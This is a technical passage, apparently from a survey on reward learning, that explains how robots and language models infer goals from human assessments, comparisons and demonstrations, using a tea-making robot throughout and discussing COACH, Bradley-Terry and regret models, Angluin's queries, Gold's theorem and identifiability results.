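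The learner also has to link each assessment to the right action. People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds takes roughly 6 to 24 further actions in that time. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore credited each assessment to the action six steps earlier. The best delay varies, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that a delay of just over one second worked for COACH in a different setting.

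On the wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The test shows that COACH works on a real robot, but the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the training strategies that COACH supports.

Najar and colleagues point out that the gradient shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, which may be a drawback. If a robot chooses between two actions and picks the wrong one 99% of the time, each "bad" from its owner moves the parameter by only $0.01\alpha$, so the owner may have to repeat it many times. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot used a variant that changes the preference for an action directly.

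Designers rarely know which meaning a teacher has in mind, so an algorithm that worked under several would be useful. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount. The paper's version multiplies the assessment at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Shah, Halpern and colleagues prove that this version converges when the teacher gives rewards, right-or-wrong labels or advantages, although it may stop at a policy that is only locally best.

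The proof for labels assumes that a learner that always acts correctly will keep collecting approval forever. If the task ends when the cup is on the table, the approvals end too, and circling can again earn more approval than finishing. Advantages are safer to add up because they average to zero over the current policy's actions, so a learner that keeps following that policy can't expect to gain anything from later ones. Another option is to let the learner infer how to interpret the assessments from other evidence about the goal.

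### How people use praise and punishment

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough test of whether people intend the learner to maximise the rewards they give. Participants trained virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. The grid had nine tiles, and the correct route took four steps. After each step, the participant responded on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

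In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 isolated steps by different dogs, covering every possible move. Ho and colleagues found at least one loop that a reward-maximising dog could exploit in the responses of 36 of the 39 people. One loop took the dog three steps along the path and then back to the start through the garden, and it earned an average of +1.20 per lap. Most participants seem to have realised that a dog would find this worthwhile, since 35 of the 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

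Their responses fell into two main patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the label reading predicts. Another 16 mostly rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. That pattern fits neither the label reading nor the reward reading. It also creates an even easier loop, since the dog can earn rewards by walking back and forth on the path.

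A follow-up with 80 people tested whether the mixture of treats and scolding had affected the earlier results. Half used only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used only words. The results hardly differed: 36 of 40 people in one group and 35 of 40 in the other produced loops. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports the related result that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

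Judging isolated steps is an unusual way to train a dog, so Ho and colleagues also had people train a single dog that seemed to learn over several days. They had programmed its improvement in advance. On the eighth day, after two perfect days, the dog walked the loop through the garden. The loop earned an average of +0.67, and 24 of 37 people gave it a net reward (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, the first report of this experiment). With seven perfect days before the loop, the average fell to +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. Praise for correct steps also faded, but it didn't disappear.

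The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used dogs or a virtual child that actually learned from the responses. Some of the learners maximised reward and the others treated the responses as signals about which actions were correct. Simulated teachers could train every type of learner with a suitable set of rewards. People taught the whole task to the learners that treated responses as signals. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path, but often walked around collecting praise and never went into the house.

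People did not respond to this by praising the intermediate steps less. In the first of these experiments, they gave slightly more of this praise to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. The learners were virtual and their world was tiny, and someone training a real dog might eventually notice that it was pacing back and forth for treats. Still, people had ten rounds to notice the problem and mostly kept praising those steps. This is strong evidence against treating assessments as rewards to add up, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative, because some people rewarded the path itself and praise faded over time.

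Fading praise could mean that people judge an action against the learner's usual behaviour, or that they get tired. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. They first learned that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw it behave that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow route. If people judge actions by a fixed standard, the three groups should have assessed this route the same way.

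On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step of the slow route received these assessments:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: crossed the green tiles | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: took the safe, slow route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the safe, short route | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step therefore tended to earn praise from people whose dog had been bad and criticism from the rest. Tiredness can't explain this, because every group had trained for the same number of rounds. But the scores don't match the advantage closely. When the dog was already taking the slow route, the advantage of taking it again was zero, yet people gave that dog the lowest average score. The experiment supports the idea that assessments depend on the learner's recent behaviour, but not COACH's exact formula.

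### Comparing two attempts

A teacher can avoid some of these problems by comparing attempts. The owner doesn't have to decide whether a lukewarm cup deserves a −1 or a −3, only whether it is better than the other cup. To learn from such choices, researchers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{e^{G(\xi_1)}}{e^{G(\xi_1)} + e^{G(\xi_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\xi_1) - G(\xi_2))}}$$

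This is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and a rationality coefficient of 1. If the two attempts have equal returns, the teacher picks each with probability 50%. If one attempt's return is higher by 1, the teacher picks it with probability 73%, and if it is higher by 3, with probability 95%. The learner adjusts its reward model to make the teacher's recorded choices as likely as possible.

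The model assumes that the teacher can always rank two attempts, or at least call them equal. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, object that a teacher may reasonably refuse to do either. For example, one robot may bring the tea quickly but nearly run into a child, while another is safe but so slow that the tea goes cold. Researchers often discard such pairs, but Drago and colleagues keep them because a refusal shows where two aims conflict. Their model gives each attempt a separate score for each aim, and makes a refusal likely when each attempt is much better on a different aim. Their model is harder to fit because its loss is not convex, so a learner may get stuck on a fit that is not the best one. They prove that any model with the properties they want must have a non-convex loss.

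There is also a dispute about what people compare. Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted rewards within each short clip, and most later work has done the same. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones:

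$$\text{regret}(\xi) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

The stars mean that the learner acts optimally from then on. The probability of choosing a clip takes the same form as before, but with negative regret in place of the return.

The summed-reward and regret models can give different predictions when a clip ends before the task does. Suppose serving the tea gives a reward of 10 and each step gives −1, with no discounting. In one clip the robot takes two steps towards the table, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that the owner will choose each clip half the time. Almost any owner would prefer the first clip, which has a regret of 0. Each step away adds 2 to the regret, 1 for the step itself and 1 for the step back, so the second clip has a regret of 4. The regret model therefore predicts that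 the owner will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. They also proved that a learner with unlimited comparisons can recover a reward function equivalent to the true one if people choose by regret, but that the summed-reward model lacks this guarantee in several settings.

Judging by regret requires more of the teacher, who has to know what the best behaviour would have been. It also separates good decisions from good luck, which people may not do. Suppose one robot starts with a broken kettle and does everything right, and another starts beside a fresh pot and dawdles. The first has lower regret, but an owner who cares about results may prefer the second.

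The choice of model may matter less in practice than this suggests. Knox and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by summed reward. The learner ends up with something close to the optimal advantage of each action, which does little harm as long as the designers deal with one particular pitfall. Loops are a danger here as well, because adding the same amount to the reward for every step can make circling yield more total reward than finishing, even though it changes no comparison between clips of equal length.

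People's habits may not be fixed either. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran three studies that showed people the quantities behind a preference model, trained them to use it, or reworded the question. Each intervention moved people's choices towards the intended model. A designer can therefore choose a model and then ask for comparisons in a way that suits it, though this takes more effort than just collecting clicks.

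### How little one assessment contains

A choice between two attempts carries at most one bit of information, as Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. Picking out one goal from a million candidates therefore takes at least 20 comparisons, even if the teacher never makes a mistake and every question splits the remaining candidates in half. Real comparisons carry less than one bit. If the learner is already 90% sure of the answer, it can expect to learn about 0.47 bits. If the question is evenly balanced but the teacher answers wrongly 10% of the time, the learner can expect about 0.53 bits.

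Wilde and colleagues suggest giving the teacher a slider to show how much better one attempt is than another. They assume that reward is a sum of features $\phi$ with weights $w$. From a reliable choice of attempt $P$ over attempt $Q$, the learner can infer only that $w \cdot (\phi^P - \phi^Q) \ge 0$, which leaves all the weights on one side of a plane as candidates. A slider position between the extremes turns the inequality into an equation. Robots learned more effectively from sliders than from plain choices in a driving simulation and two studies with people. The learner still has to estimate what a given person means by pushing the slider halfway.

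More detailed answers don't help with attempts that the learner never makes. Suppose making tea takes ten steps, each with five possible actions, only one of them right. If the owner judges only the finished tea, the robot may have to try up to $5^{10}$ sequences, or nearly ten million, before the owner calls one good. If the owner judges every step and the robot can try again after a mistake, it needs at most 50 assessments. But this requires an owner who watches closely and knows the right action at each step, and a robot that doesn't hide its mistakes.

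Even then, "bad" rules out only one of the five actions. The robot still has to try the other four, and one of them might be putting the electric kettle on the gas stove. Najar and colleagues note that human teachers often try to guide the robot's next action as well as assess its last one.

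## When do two channels identify more than one?

A demonstration can remove most of this search, because it gives the robot a good cup of tea to start from. The robot can then change one thing at a time and ask the owner about each change.

### Ten features of a cup of tea

Suppose a cup of tea has ten features with two possible values each, such as milk or no milk and a blue or red mug. For each feature, the owner either insists on one value or doesn't mind. There are then $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different cups and $3^{10}$, or 59,049, rules the owner might have.

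The owner makes one cup, with milk, in the blue mug. For each of the ten features, the owner either insists on the value in this cup or doesn't mind, so 1,024 rules remain. The robot then makes the same tea in the red mug. If the owner calls it bad, the mug has to be blue, and if the owner calls it good, the colour doesn't matter. The robot makes nine more attempts, each changing one other feature of the original cup, and the owner's judgements of them identify the rest of the rule exactly.

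No method can guarantee a result in fewer than ten attempts, since each answer at best halves the number of remaining rules. A robot that knows more in advance can need fewer. For example, if it knows that the owner insists on exactly one feature, it can change five features at once to find out which half contains that feature. Repeating this halving finds the feature in at most four attempts.

Without the demonstration, the robot first has to find a good cup. If the owner insists on all ten features, only one cup in 1,024 is acceptable, and the robot can fail 1,023 times before it knows which one. The demonstration matters much less if the owner insists on only three features, because one cup in eight is then acceptable and a robot picking at random will find a good one after about eight attempts.

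Demonstrations alone can work well if the owner varies the details that don't matter. If the owner tosses a coin to choose the colour of the mug, there is a 99.8% chance that ten demonstrations will include both colours. But if the owner always takes the blue mug out of habit, the demonstrations never show whether the red one is acceptable. The learner could find out from a single assessment of tea served in the red mug.

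The example depends on some generous assumptions, including that the owner never gives a wrong label. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the robot has a 65% chance of misjudging at least one feature. Asking about each change five times and following the majority reduces this to about 8% if the errors are independent, but takes 50 attempts.

The robot also needs a complete list of features and a way to change each one separately. If the red mug is thinner, so that tea cools faster in it, the owner may call the tea bad because it is lukewarm. A robot without temperature on its list will conclude that the owner dislikes the mug's colour.

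Finally, the features must not interact. Suppose an owner accepts tea with milk or with lemon, but not with both or with neither. Starting from tea with milk, the robot learns that leaving out the milk is bad and that adding lemon is bad. It concludes that the owner insists on milk and no lemon. Following this rule, it will never serve a bad cup, but it won't discover that tea with only lemon is acceptable.

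### Starting from an example

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives a general theory of learning by asking questions. An assessed attempt corresponds to what Angluin calls a membership query, which asks whether one item belongs to the set the teacher has in mind. When only one of the $2^n$ combinations of $n$ features is right, any method that uses only these queries needs $2^n - 1$ of them in the worst case. This is because each "bad" answer rules out only one combination, and the teacher may answer "bad" until only one combination remains untried.

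Angluin also shows how much an example helps, even when several different recipes are acceptable. In this part of the paper, each recipe is a list of things that must be present, and extra things never hurt. For instance, a breakfast tray might be acceptable if it has tea and milk, or coffee and sugar. The method works like this:

1. The learner starts with an acceptable tray from the teacher.
2. It removes one item and asks whether the tray is still acceptable. If so, it leaves the item off, and otherwise it puts the item back.
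3. Once it has tried every item, the tray holds exactly one recipe, which the learner adds to its list.
4. It asks the teacher whether the list is complete. If not, the teacher supplies an acceptable tray that the list doesn't cover, and the learner returns to step 2.

With $n$ possible items and $m$ recipes, the learner needs at most $mn$ assessed trays and $m + 1$ questions about the whole list. For 20 items and three recipes, that is 60 trays and four questions.

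The trays that the teacher supplies are essential. Angluin proves this with a rule that is, in essence, about ten pairs of items. A tray is acceptable if it contains both items from at least one pair, or if it is one special combination containing exactly one item from each pair. Even a learner that knows everything about the rule except the special combination can need 1,023 questions to find it by trial and error, but it needs none if the teacher shows it that tray.

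Step 4 is hard for the teacher, because few people could check a complete list of everything they would accept. Angluin suggests testing the list on random labelled examples instead. If the list is wrong about at least 5% of ordinary trays, 59 random examples have at least a 95% chance of exposing an error. The learner may still miss rare cases, and it needs slightly more examples in each round to keep the overall risk low.

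The second step can also be difficult. Angluin gives the example of a system that learns to recognise tumours from X-rays. To ask about one feature, the system would have to produce a realistic X-ray with that feature and no other relevant change. The robot with the thin red mug has the same problem.

### Correct examples and labelled examples

So far, demonstrations have failed only because the owner had a habit. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that correct examples can be insufficient even if the teacher eventually shows every acceptable one. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes Gold's model. A language is a set of strings. The learner sees an endless sequence of examples and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct guess. Gold considered two kinds of sequence. One contains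 every string in the language and no others. The other contains every possible string, each labelled to show whether it is in the language.

In this model, the robot can learn the ten-feature rule from correct examples alone. It guesses the narrowest rule that covers every cup shown so far, and this guess is right once the owner has shown every acceptable cup. The owner with the blue mug never shows them all. More generally, correct examples are enough whenever each example fits only finitely many of the candidate languages, by a theorem of Angluin's that Lange and colleagues present.

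Gold proved that no learner can succeed from correct examples if the candidates include every finite language and at least one infinite one. To see why in a simpler case, suppose the owner lets the robot refill the teapot either up to some fixed number of times or as often as it likes. At first the owner only ever refills the pot once. A robot that can learn any fixed limit must eventually guess a limit of one, and the owner then starts refilling the pot twice. When the robot guesses two, the owner moves on to three, and so on. If the owner has no limit, all of these demonstrations are correct, but the robot keeps changing its guess forever.

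With labelled examples, the robot can learn the limit as soon as it sees one refill too many labelled "bad". The same idea works for any list of candidates that the learner can check one by one. The learner guesses the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate disagrees with the right one about some string, and when that string arrives its label rules the wrong candidate out.

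Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply this theory to language models that produce fluent but false statements. They let $K$ be the set of true statements and $G$ the set of statements the model can produce. A detector sees true statements one after another and can check whether a given statement is in $G$. It must eventually settle on whether $G$ contains anything false. They prove that a detector can do this for a collection of candidate sets $K$ exactly when a learner could identify $K$ from true statements alone, which is impossible for most collections.

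True statements never rule out a candidate that contains all the truths and some falsehoods. If a detector existed, a learner could give it such a candidate as though it were the output of a language model, and the detector would flag the falsehoods, so detection can't be easier than identification.

One illustration in the paper is mistaken, although the theorem still holds. Its candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and Karbasi and colleagues conclude that no detector works for them. But a learner can identify the right set by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. If $K$ is the even numbers, the divisor will eventually be 2, and the detector can then look for odd numbers in $G$.

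When the examples include false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. The detector waits for a statement that is labelled "false" and is in $G$. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models with human feedback. The support is limited, because their labels are never wrong and cover every possible statement, and the theorem sets no bound on how many labels the detector needs. However, their method uses only the labels for statements the model can produce, so experts who labelled only the model's outputs could get the same result, given enough time.

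Labelled errors matter less to a learner that only has to act acceptably. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that a learner can eventually produce new correct strings from correct examples alone, for any countable collection of infinite languages (cited by Karbasi and colleagues). Joshi and colleagues' voting method similarly gives good answers without identifying the teacher's standard.

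### Hot tea and the risk of a spill

The robot needs a reward function, not just a list of acceptable cups, when it has to weigh a hotter cup against a greater risk of spilling it. The question is then which reward functions the robot can tell apart using each channel.

A data source's invariance partition, as Skalse and colleagues define it, groups together the reward functions that the source can't distinguish. Two sources are incomparable if each can distinguish some pair of reward functions that the other can't. Using both then leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, because the combined data distinguish every pair that either source distinguishes.

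Here is a small case. The owner can pour slowly, which always gives a slightly cool cup, or quickly, which gives a hot cup half the time and a spill the other half. The owner is Boltzmann-rational with a coefficient of 1 and pours slowly 73% of the time, which means that pouring slowly is worth 1 more on average. The robot also asks the owner to compare finished cups. The owner makes no mistakes here, and always prefers the hot cup to the cool one and the cool one to a spill. The table gives four reward functions that the robot might consider:

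| Reward function | Hot cup | Cool cup | Spill | Fits the demonstrations | Fits the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 | Yes | No |
| C | 12 | 4 | 1 | No | Yes |
| D | 4.1 | 4 | 1.9 | Yes | Yes |

Demonstrations can't rule out B, under which the owner enjoys spills, because they depend only on the average reward for pouring quickly, which is 3 under A, B and D. Comparisons rule out B immediately. But they contain only the order of the three outcomes, so they can't rule out C, under which a hot cup is so good that it justifies the risk. Demonstrations rule out C, since an owner with those rewards would nearly always pour quickly.

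A and D fit both kinds of data. This doesn't matter in the owner's kitchen, where pouring slowly is best under either. With a steadier kettle that spills only 10% of the time, pouring quickly is worth 4.6 under A and 3.88 under D, while pouring slowly is still worth 4, so the robot would need to know which is right to choose how to pour.

### What unlimited data leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out the remaining ambiguity for many kinds of data. They assume that the learner has unlimited data and a correct model of the teacher, including the rationality coefficient. One kind of ambiguity that appears repeatedly is potential shaping, which changes a reward function $R$ into

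$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each situation. For example, let $\Phi$ be 5 when the kettle is full and 0 otherwise, with a discount of 0.9. The robot gets an extra 4.5 for filling the kettle. When it empties the kettle on the next step it loses 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting, so the total is unchanged. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, in any environment.

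Another kind of ambiguity appeared in the pouring example. If an action can have several outcomes, the learner can raise the reward for one and lower it for another, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this redistribution. The table summarises their main results:

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| The complete policy of an optimal teacher | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal, including how bad the other actions are |
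| The complete policy of a Boltzmann-rational teacher | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only the rewards for impossible events |
| Noisy comparisons of complete attempts | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting situation, and rewards for events that can't be reached |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | The scale of the rewards and, in some tasks, everything except their order and which are zero, as well as rewards for impossible events |

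The result for the optimal teacher assumes that the teacher takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Under that assumption, an owner who never uses the red mug must think it worse. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is demanding. Without it, a reward of zero everywhere is possible again.

Trajectories provide less information than a complete policy. A Boltzmann-rational teacher takes every action occasionally, so unlimited trajectories leave out only the states that can't be reached. An optimal teacher may avoid large parts of the environment, and its trajectories then show only that the rewards there aren't high enough to make a visit worthwhile.

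Noisy comparisons leave so little open because the rate of mistakes reveals the size of a difference. If the learner can compare a single step with an empty clip, which has a return of 0, then the probability $P$ that the teacher prefers the step gives its reward directly:

$$R(s, a, s') = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality coefficient, solved for the reward. In the pouring example, an owner who made Boltzmann mistakes would choose the hot cup over the spill 98% of the time under A and 90% of the time under D, so comparisons could also distinguish A from D. A teacher who makes mistakes can therefore teach the learner more than a teacher who never does. But this works only if the mistakes have exactly the assumed form, and the learner has to repeat the same question many times to measure how often the teacher chooses each option.

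### Why a second channel may add little

According to Skalse and colleagues, most data sources seem to leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined in a fixed environment. This limits the practical value of their theorem about incomparable sources. For example, a learner with unlimited noisy comparisons of clips can determine the reward for everything that can happen, so demonstrations add no information.

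The overlap is even greater if rewards depend only on the situation and the action. Redistribution is then impossible, and the policy of a Boltzmann-rational teacher leaves the same kind of ambiguity as noisy comparisons of complete attempts.

Much of the remaining ambiguity is also harmless. If the robot only needs an optimal policy for the kitchen where it learned, demonstrations from any of the usual types of teacher would be enough, and so would noisy comparisons. But error-free comparisons can fail when actions have uncertain results, because the order of the outcomes doesn't show which risks are worth taking. A designer could add demonstrations, as in the pouring example, or ask whether the owner would rather have a cool cup or a coin toss between a hot cup and a spill. With enough comparisons between gambles like this, the remaining ambiguity no longer affects the optimal policy.

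The ten-feature example fits this pattern. A robot that could make all 1,024 cups and have the owner assess each one would know the rule without any demonstration, so the demonstration only reduces the number of attempts. That reduction can be very large, but Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data, so their theorems don't measure it. They leave for future work how much a limited amount of each kind of data reveals.

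### Moving to another kitchen

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data do not rule out redistribution, a small change in the outcomes of actions can make the learned rewards useless.

In the owner's kitchen, pouring quickly produces a hot cup or a spill with equal probability, and its average reward is 3. The robot then moves to a kitchen where the chance of a spill is 40%. If a hot cup is worth 488 and a spill −482, the average reward rises to 100. If a hot cup is worth −512 and a spill 518, it falls to −100. Both reward functions give an average of 3 in the old kitchen, so demonstrations there fit them equally well. In general, the learner could assign any average reward to each action whose outcome probabilities have changed and still fit the old data.

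A sensible learner would reject such extreme numbers because of its own assumptions, not because of the data. The theorem also requires a reward function that distinguishes between outcomes of the same action. When it applies, it covers demonstrations from both optimal and Boltzmann-rational teachers. Noisy comparisons of actual outcomes avoid the problem because they separate the reward for a hot cup from the reward for a spill. Even these comparisons can't help if the new kitchen contains situations that never arose in the old one.

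Watching the owner in a second kitchen can do more than adding a second channel in the first. Take the steadier kettle, which spills 10% of the time, and suppose the owner uses it to pour quickly 65% of the time. Pouring quickly must then be worth about 0.6 more than pouring slowly. Let $h$, $c$ and $p$ be the rewards for a hot cup, a cool cup and a spill. The two kitchens give

$$0.5h + 0.5p = c - 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.9h + 0.1p = c + 0.6$$

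The solution is $h = c + 1$ and $p = c - 3$, so A is the only reward function in the table that fits. The robot found it from demonstrations alone. The value of $c$ is still unknown, but adding the same amount to all three rewards changes nothing here.

The same reasoning works for longer tasks. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, give a formula for every reward function that explains a given policy, when the demonstrator balances reward against keeping its choices varied. At time $t$ it is

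$$r_t(s, a) = \ln \pi_t(a \mid s) - \gamma \, \mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')] + \nu_t(s)$$

The learner can choose the numbers $\nu_t(s)$ freely, apart from a final value of 0, and each choice gives another reward function that fits. With ten situations and five actions, there are 50 unknown rewards at each step. One environment gives 50 equations but adds ten unknown values of $\nu$, making 60 unknowns. A second environment with the same rewards adds 50 equations but only ten unknowns, for a total of 100 equations and 70 unknowns. The new equations can remove nearly all of the ambiguity if the two environments differ enough, but they only repeat the old ones if the environments work in the same way.

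Skalse and colleagues credit two earlier papers, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), with finding that several tasks reduce ambiguity. In the second paper, an agent acts for the same person in a series of tasks and proposes a policy for each. If the policy is worse than what the person would have done, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right one. The agent tries to keep the number of surprises low. This setup uses both channels as well as several environments, because the person's surprise assesses the agent's attempt and the correction is a demonstration.

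A change of environment can also reveal a habit. If the blue mug is in the dishwasher and the owner happily makes tea in the red one, the robot learns what it would have learned by serving tea in the red mug. This avoids the risk of serving a bad cup, but the robot has to hide the blue mug or wait until it's unavailable. If the owner instead waits for the blue mug to be clean, the robot still can't be sure how bad the red one is.

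When a second environment isn't available, the learner can narrow the possibilities by assuming that the reward function is simple. Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that change as seldom as possible over time, and rewards that combine only a few features. They give an efficient, exact algorithm for the first case. In small grid worlds, the rewards they recovered were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. Assuming simplicity will mislead the learner if the teacher's real goal is complicated, and the learner can't detect the mistake from the demonstrations, because the simple reward function fits them perfectly.

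### Comparisons with two fixed points

Two kinds of assessment can also complement each other. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study this for language models whose users disagree about what makes a good answer. The usual Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score, so it can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the people love and half hate. A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean score $r$ and a spread $s$. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

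$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is now the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Comparisons alone can't determine the means and spreads. Adding the same amount to both means leaves their difference unchanged, and doubling the means and spreads leaves the fraction unchanged. For example, means of 2 and 1 with spreads of 3 and 4 give a fraction of 1/5, and so do means of 4 and 2 with spreads of 6 and 8, so 58% of people prefer the first answer in both cases.

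Fang and colleagues add two yes/no labels to individual answers, which record whether the answer is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. They call these thresholds anchors. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values of $\Phi^{-1}$ for the proportions of people who place an answer above each threshold. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2} \quad \text{and} \quad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

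In the tea example, let the threshold for "drinkable" be 0 and the threshold for "good" be 1. If 69% of guests find the milk tea drinkable and 31% find it good, its mean is 0.5 and its spread is about 1. If the figures for the lemon tea are 60% and 40%, its mean is also 0.5 but its spread is about 2. Guests comparing the two teas would split evenly, so their choices wouldn't show that opinions of the lemon tea vary more. The milk tea is the better choice for a host who wants to serve as few undrinkable cups as possible.

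In this case, the anchors are enough to identify both numbers without any comparisons. The two kinds of data therefore don't complement each other as error-free comparisons and demonstrations did in the pouring example. The comparisons still add data about the same numbers, and Fang and colleagues train on both kinds together. Their method recovered the means and spreads in a simulation and did better than other reward models on four real datasets in which people or AI judges disagreed.

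The anchor labels in the experiments on real data came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. Fang and colleagues placed the two thresholds at fixed positions in the distribution of these scores, so an answer is above the high threshold if it scored well relative to the others, whether or not people would find it good enough. The experiments show that such rough labels improve a reward model, but a learner that needs to know what people would accept still has to ask them.

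## How are the two kinds of evidence combined in one estimate?

The table for the pouring example marked each reward function as either fitting the data or not. But a real owner sometimes picks the worse cup by mistake, and a learner that rules out reward functions could then permanently discard the right one. It is safer to give every reward function a probability and adjust it after each signal. Demonstrations and assessments can then contribute to the same estimate, as long as the learner can calculate how likely each signal is under each reward function.

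### Every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, calculate these likelihoods by treating every signal as a choice. The teacher picks an option $c$ from a choice set $\mathcal{C}$. A grounding function $\psi$ turns each option into a trajectory, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a word or a button press. The teacher is Boltzmann-rational, so

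$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta G_R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta G_R(\psi(c'))}}$$

where $G_R$ is the return under the reward function $R$. The choice set and the grounding depend on the kind of signal:

| Signal | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the teacher could have produced | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two attempts shown | That attempt |
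| Reward or punishment | "Good" and "bad" | "Good" stands for the attempt, and "bad" for what the teacher expected the learner to do |

For a comparison, this formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality coefficient added. For a demonstration, the sum runs over every possible trajectory, so learners usually have to approximate it. If the results of actions depend on chance, the owner can't choose a whole trajectory, so the learner uses the earlier formula for single actions, based on $Q_R$.

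The last row relies on MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people judge a learner against its earlier behaviour. Oddly, this means that a robot that does exactly what its owner expects is as likely to hear "bad" as "good".

The choice set is often implicit. For example, an owner who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead, so the robot can infer that the owner preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds of feedback in this way, including ratings and corrections. But the learner has to guess an implicit choice set, and a wrong guess can distort what it learns.

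Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula with the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Suppose the teacher's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Of all distributions that meet this condition, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it assumes as little as possible about the teacher beyond the condition itself. For example, if one of two cups is better than the other by 1, an average shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to $\beta = 1$.

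To combine several signals $c_1, \ldots, c_n$, the learner multiplies their likelihoods:

$$P(R \mid c_1, \ldots, c_n) \propto P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid R)$$

Each signal has its own choice set, grounding and rationality coefficient. The rule assumes that the signals are independent given the reward function, meaning that once the learner knows what the owner wants, seeing one signal doesn't help it predict another. Habits and repeated mistakes break this assumption.

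### Is clockwise stirring required?

Suppose the owner stirs the tea clockwise in three demonstrations, and the robot has to work out whether clockwise stirring is required or the direction doesn't matter. It starts by giving each possibility a probability of one half.

If clockwise stirring is required, the owner always stirs clockwise, so the likelihood of the three demonstrations is 1. If the direction doesn't matter and the owner has no habit, the likelihood is $(1/2)^3$, or 1/8. The probability that clockwise stirring is required is therefore

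$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/8} = \frac{8}{9}$$

If the robot allows for an owner who stirs clockwise 90% of the time out of habit, the second likelihood becomes $0.9^3$, or 0.729, and the probability is only $1/1.729$, or 0.58.

The robot then stirs anticlockwise, and the owner calls the result fine. If the owner's assessments are wrong 10% of the time, the likelihood of "fine" is 0.1 if clockwise stirring is required and 0.9 if it isn't.

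| Probability that clockwise stirring is required | Assuming no habit | Allowing for a 90% habit |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After three clockwise demonstrations | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| After "fine" for an anticlockwise attempt | 0.47 | 0.13 |

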